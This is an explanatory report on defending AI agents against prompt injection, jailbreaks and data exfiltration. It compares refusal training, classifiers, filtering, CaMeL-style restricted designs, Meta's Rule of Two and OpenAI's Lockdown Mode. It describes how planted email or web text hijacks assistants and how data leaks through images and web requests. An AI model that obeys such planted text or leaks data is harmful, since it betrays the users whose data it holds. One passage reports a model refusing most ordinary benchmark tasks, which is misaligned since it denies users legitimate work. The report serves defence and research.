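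The other figure comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), which reports a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched several monthly versions of the archive for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. The malicious category includes attempts to delete people's files as well as to steal data, so the 32% does not measure theft alone. Google also gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be only a handful of pages if the base was very small.

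Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were less sophisticated than the methods researchers had published in 2025. The example Google gives appears to be a website author's experiment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either. However, Forcepoint's researchers took identical templates on several sites as a sign that some people were using organized tools.

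Neither scan is strong evidence about the risk to a mail assistant. The planted text reached Superhuman, Deep Research and Copilot through private email, which Common Crawl does not contain. An attacker who wants one company's data also has more reason to email its employees than to publish a web page and wait for their assistants to find it.

The situation on the web may also have changed since February 2026. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. Google had expected attacks to grow in number and sophistication, partly because more capable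 agents are more valuable targets.

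## Which defences work against which of the three

A defence usually acts on one step of an attack, so it may stop a jailbreak and do nothing about a leak. For the mail assistant, the provider can train the model to refuse harmful requests or to ignore instructions it finds in email. The developer can filter the shop's email before the model reads it, or restrict what the model can do afterwards. The mail program can block images from loading or block outgoing messages.

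| Defence | Where it acts | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's decision to answer or act | Main protection, but not complete | Helps only if the injected request looks harmful | Protects some memorized data; rarely stops a transfer that looks ordinary |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers, outside the model | Can block a harmful answer after the model has given it | Help if built to detect injections | Help if built to detect private data |
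| Training against injected instructions | The model's decision about whom to obey | Some benefit, mainly when the provider's rules are in the system message | Large reduction, no guarantee | Fewer thefts that begin with an injection |
| Marking or filtering untrusted content | Text on its way into the context | None if the user types the jailbreak | Reduction, but weak against attacks adapted to it | Fewer thefts that begin with an injection |
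| Restrictive designs such as CaMeL | The choice of actions, and where data may go | None | Planted text can't add actions but can distort content | Strong if the rules about data are switched on |
| User approval | The moment before an action | None, since the attacker is the user | Stops actions that the user recognizes as wrong | Stops only transfers that need approval |
| Limits on links, images and requests | The output channel | None | None | Closes the routes they cover |
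| Access controls | The data source | None | Limit what a hijacked agent can reach | Also prevent some leaks that involve no attack |

### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training does little against most injections, because most injected requests are for ordinary tasks, such as filling in a form, as Superhuman's assistant did. It matters more for protecting private data that a model has memorized. In that case the attacker is the user and reads the data in the reply, so blocking outgoing links and images would not help.

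Classifiers detect only what their developers built them to detect. One built to detect weapons information would let a bank statement through. Even a classifier built to detect injections can miss one, as Microsoft's missed the EchoLeak email.

### Training and filtering against injections

Training a model to resist injected instructions can also help it resist jailbreaks. The IH-Challenge experiment showed this when the provider's safety policy was in the system message. Such training reduces data exfiltration only indirectly, by making the model less likely to obey an email that asks for the data.

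Developers who can't retrain a model can change the text it receives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple ways to do this. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text.

Another method is to filter the text before the agent reads it. *PromptArmor* (2025) tested a filter based on GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle mail, banking, travel and workplace chat, and some of the text they read contains planted instructions. None of the attacks succeeded with the filter, compared with 54.5% without any defence.

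In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues agree that filters make attacks harder, because an attacker has to deceive the detector as well as the agent. But they argue that filters and training are heuristic and can't guarantee to stop every attack. The evidence supports them. Adaptive attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of them more than 90% of the time. *PromptArmor* was not one of the 12, but its perfect score was against the benchmark's own attacks, which is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the filter is there.

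### Small failure rates and repeated attempts

Nasr and colleagues hoped that stricter testing would lead to reliable defences. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) did not expect any soon. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found large differences between older and newer models. They adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases against each of five models. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general robustness. With 949 cases, the true rate even for these attacks could be as high as 0.4%. Fable 5's result is also hard to interpret, because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack. The researchers suspect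 that the model associated the benchmark with attacks.

Attackers can retry, however. In OpenAI's internal test, attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At the 3.77% success rate for Astra's predecessor, the attacker would need about 18. These numbers are only a rough guide, but a patient attacker might still succeed after an improvement of that size, even though it would stop a casual one.

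Retrying is also easier for some attackers than for others. Someone attempting a jailbreak sees every answer and can adjust the next request, but the provider can also see the attempts and may close the account. Someone who plants text in an email usually can't see how the assistant responded, but can send the email to thousands of people. If a defence fails 0.21% of the time, an email processed by 10,000 assistants would succeed about 21 times. For data theft, one success may be enough, because the victim can't get the copy back.

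A low failure rate is therefore valuable, but an application that handles sensitive data also needs protection that still works when the model fails.

### Designs that restrict the agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend restricting agents to narrower jobs. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Their paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees:

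- **Action selector:** The model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot could send someone a link to their last order this way.
- **Plan, then execute:** The model decides on its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, text planted in the calendar can change what the message says but not who receives it.
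- **Map-reduce:** Separate copies of the model each read one document and return something very simple, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then lie about itself but can't affect how the others are read.
- **Dual LLM:** One model plans and uses tools without reading untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools.
- **Code, then execute:** The planning model writes a complete program, which can call tools and the other model.
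- **Context minimization:** The application deletes text that it no longer needs. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount, the application can turn the message into a database search and delete it before the model writes the reply.

Most of these designs assume that the user's own request is safe. The main exception is context minimization, which protects the car dealer against a direct injection.

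### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known example of the design in which a model writes a program. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Willison explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), using an example much like this one. Suppose the user tells the mail assistant, "Find out who wants to move Thursday's meeting and tell them Friday is fine."

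1. **A planning model reads only the user's request** and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the unread messages, finds the address of the person who wants to move the meeting, and sends "Friday is fine" to that address.
2. **An interpreter runs the program.** This is ordinary software and not a language model. It fetches the three messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
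3. **A quarantined model reads the messages** to find the address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address, so it can't pass on a paragraph of instructions.
4. **The interpreter tracks where data came from.** It records that the address came from email, which strangers can write. It attaches such records to each piece of data, along with information about who may read it.
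5. **The interpreter checks a policy before it sends anything.** If the address belongs to someone the user trusts, the message goes out. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user first.

Text planted in the shop's email can't make the assistant look up a bank statement, because the program has no step that does so and the quarantined model that reads the email can't add one. The planted text might still make that model return the shop's address instead of the colleague's. Willison's Dual LLM design from 2023 was vulnerable to this sort of substitution, and CaMeL's tracking and policies are meant to prevent it.

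However, CaMeL does not stop the shop from distorting a summary. The quarantined model has to write any summary the user asks for, and planted text can make that model put the sale first. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output and suggests adding a check. That check would probably be another classifier, with the usual weaknesses.

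CaMeL is also a poor fit for a request such as "do what she asks". The planning model can't write the steps in advance, because they are in a message it isn't allowed to read.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on 629 AgentDojo attack cases, and none succeeded. The attacks were fixed in advance, but the main argument for CaMeL is that its interpreter can stop an attack without recognizing it.

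The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller give an early figure of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The adapted version in *SecureClaw* completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the competing defence completed 59. The difference between the two CaMeL figures may come from the adaptation, the model or the settings, so neither is a reliable estimate for a new application.

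Much of the drop in the number of tasks CaMeL completes seems to come from its policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking section. The policies matter for data exfiltration because they stop data from going to the wrong recipient. Without them, CaMeL still prevents planted text from adding steps, but the shop could replace the colleague's address with its own.

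CaMeL appears to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialists. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures leave out any loss from enforcing them, which may be the largest part. They also had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes code to handle results it never sees.

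CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that the median task took about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent.

CaMeL also creates work for users. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users may have to approve actions often. The CaMeL paper acknowledges the risk of user fatigue, in which people become so used to these requests that they approve everything. A policy that requires approval for every unfamiliar address protects users only to the extent that they pay attention to the requests.

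#### Later improvements

Several research groups have since extended CaMeL or tried to fix its weaknesses. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of them. One agent can treat a piece of text as untrusted data and then include it in a request to another agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. Their multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately and has the interpreter enforce this. In their adaptation of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

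Garby and colleagues found that the data tracking could miss some leaks, for example when a secret determined which steps a program skipped. They designed a small programming language for agents that labels every value by whether it is secret or untrusted. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that the labels work as intended, except for what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. With its checks always on, an agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded. The proofs show that the software enforces its rules, but someone still has to choose rules that forbid the right things.

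Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect, because they normally choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model instead wrote a program in advance that covered many possible situations. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. With this design, leading models kept up to 57% of their normal performance.

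The fixed plan prevented planted instructions from adding actions. But a misleading page could still deceive the model that looks at the screen and send the program down the wrong branch of its plan. Policies are little help here because a click might do anything, whereas sending an email and reading one are separate actions that a rule can treat differently.

#### Why CaMeL does not stop jailbreaks

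CaMeL protects the user from other people's text, but it treats the user's own request as trustworthy. If a user asks for a poison recipe, the request fails only if one of the models refuses or a separate classifier blocks it. CaMeL would not have stopped the spies who misused Claude Code either, because their own instructions would have formed the trusted plan.

The same assumption can let injections through. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the planning model treats it as part of what the user wants. Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's message first, but this again relies on recognizing attacks.

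### The Agents Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild an agent around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31 of that year, offers a simpler rule, inspired partly by Willison's lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
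- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta's example is also a mail assistant. Without A, it reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it works in a test environment with no sensitive data. Without C, it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most people would probably accept only the last restriction, since an assistant that can't read a new customer's email or the user's own mailbox isn't much use.

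The rule covers more than the trifecta because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. Willison welcomed this, since an injected instruction could delete files without stealing anything. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

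Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not just private ones. An agent without B can change things freely only where the changes matter little for the user's security, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent but harder to apply. Suppose an agent looks after a sports club's public website and reads messages from visitors. Nothing on the site is private, so a developer might think the agent lacks B. By Ayzenberg's definition, the agent has all three properties if the club would mind a visitor wiping the site. The developer therefore has to decide which systems matter before applying the rule, and a developer who could do that reliably might have noticed the danger anyway. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available. It is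 probably most useful for getting developers to discuss early on which systems matter.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security measures and acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule doesn't address jailbreaks. Meta lists "attacker uplift", meaning help that an agent gives to someone with harmful aims, among the threats the rule doesn't cover. It also doesn't cover less serious results of injection, such as false information in a reply.

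### Protections that vendors have deployed

Limits on outgoing traffic take effect after the model has followed the planted text. Several vendors added them after researchers demonstrated leaks. Amazon stopped displaying links in Amazon Q for Business, and Anthropic stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links.

OpenAI offers the most extensive set of limits as an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which it describes in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting became available to organizations in February 2026 and began to reach personal accounts in June. OpenAI intends it for people who handle sensitive information, such as executives, and says most users don't need it.

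In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also switches off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and may prevent it from displaying images in ordinary replies, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. These restrictions cover the kinds of route used in ShadowLeak (a web request) and EchoLeak (an image).

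OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode does not prevent prompt injections. Text planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting doesn't affect memory or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also doesn't guarantee that no data will leak, since data may still get out through connected apps or an unanticipated combination of features.

Connected apps are the hardest part to restrict, because people connect them so that ChatGPT can act in them. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks app actions that conflict with its protections. In larger organizations, administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises administrators not to let ChatGPT write to an app, even a trusted one, unless they know an attacker couldn't see the result. The GitHub connector posed this risk because it let agents propose changes in public, where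 an attacker could see them.

People who leave Lockdown Mode off have less strict protections. OpenAI lists isolated environments for running code, monitoring, and measures against leaks through web addresses, though it doesn't explain the last of these in its announcement. It also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features, including network access in Codex, and plans to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards are good enough. Users still have to decide whether to use a labelled feature, and they may have no good way to judge the risk.

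ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, shows how much these protections can differ. It launched in October 2025 with a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. Willison called this very smart, because a hijacked agent can't use accounts it isn't logged in to. Atlas also had a "Watch Mode", which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user switched away. When Willison tried it with GitHub and an online bank, the agent kept working.

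Limits on outgoing traffic don't help when the data goes to a legitimate user, such as an employee who asks the company's assistant what their manager earns. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and keep it to permitted tasks. In the salary example, the assistant would have to look up records with the employee's access rights instead of its own.
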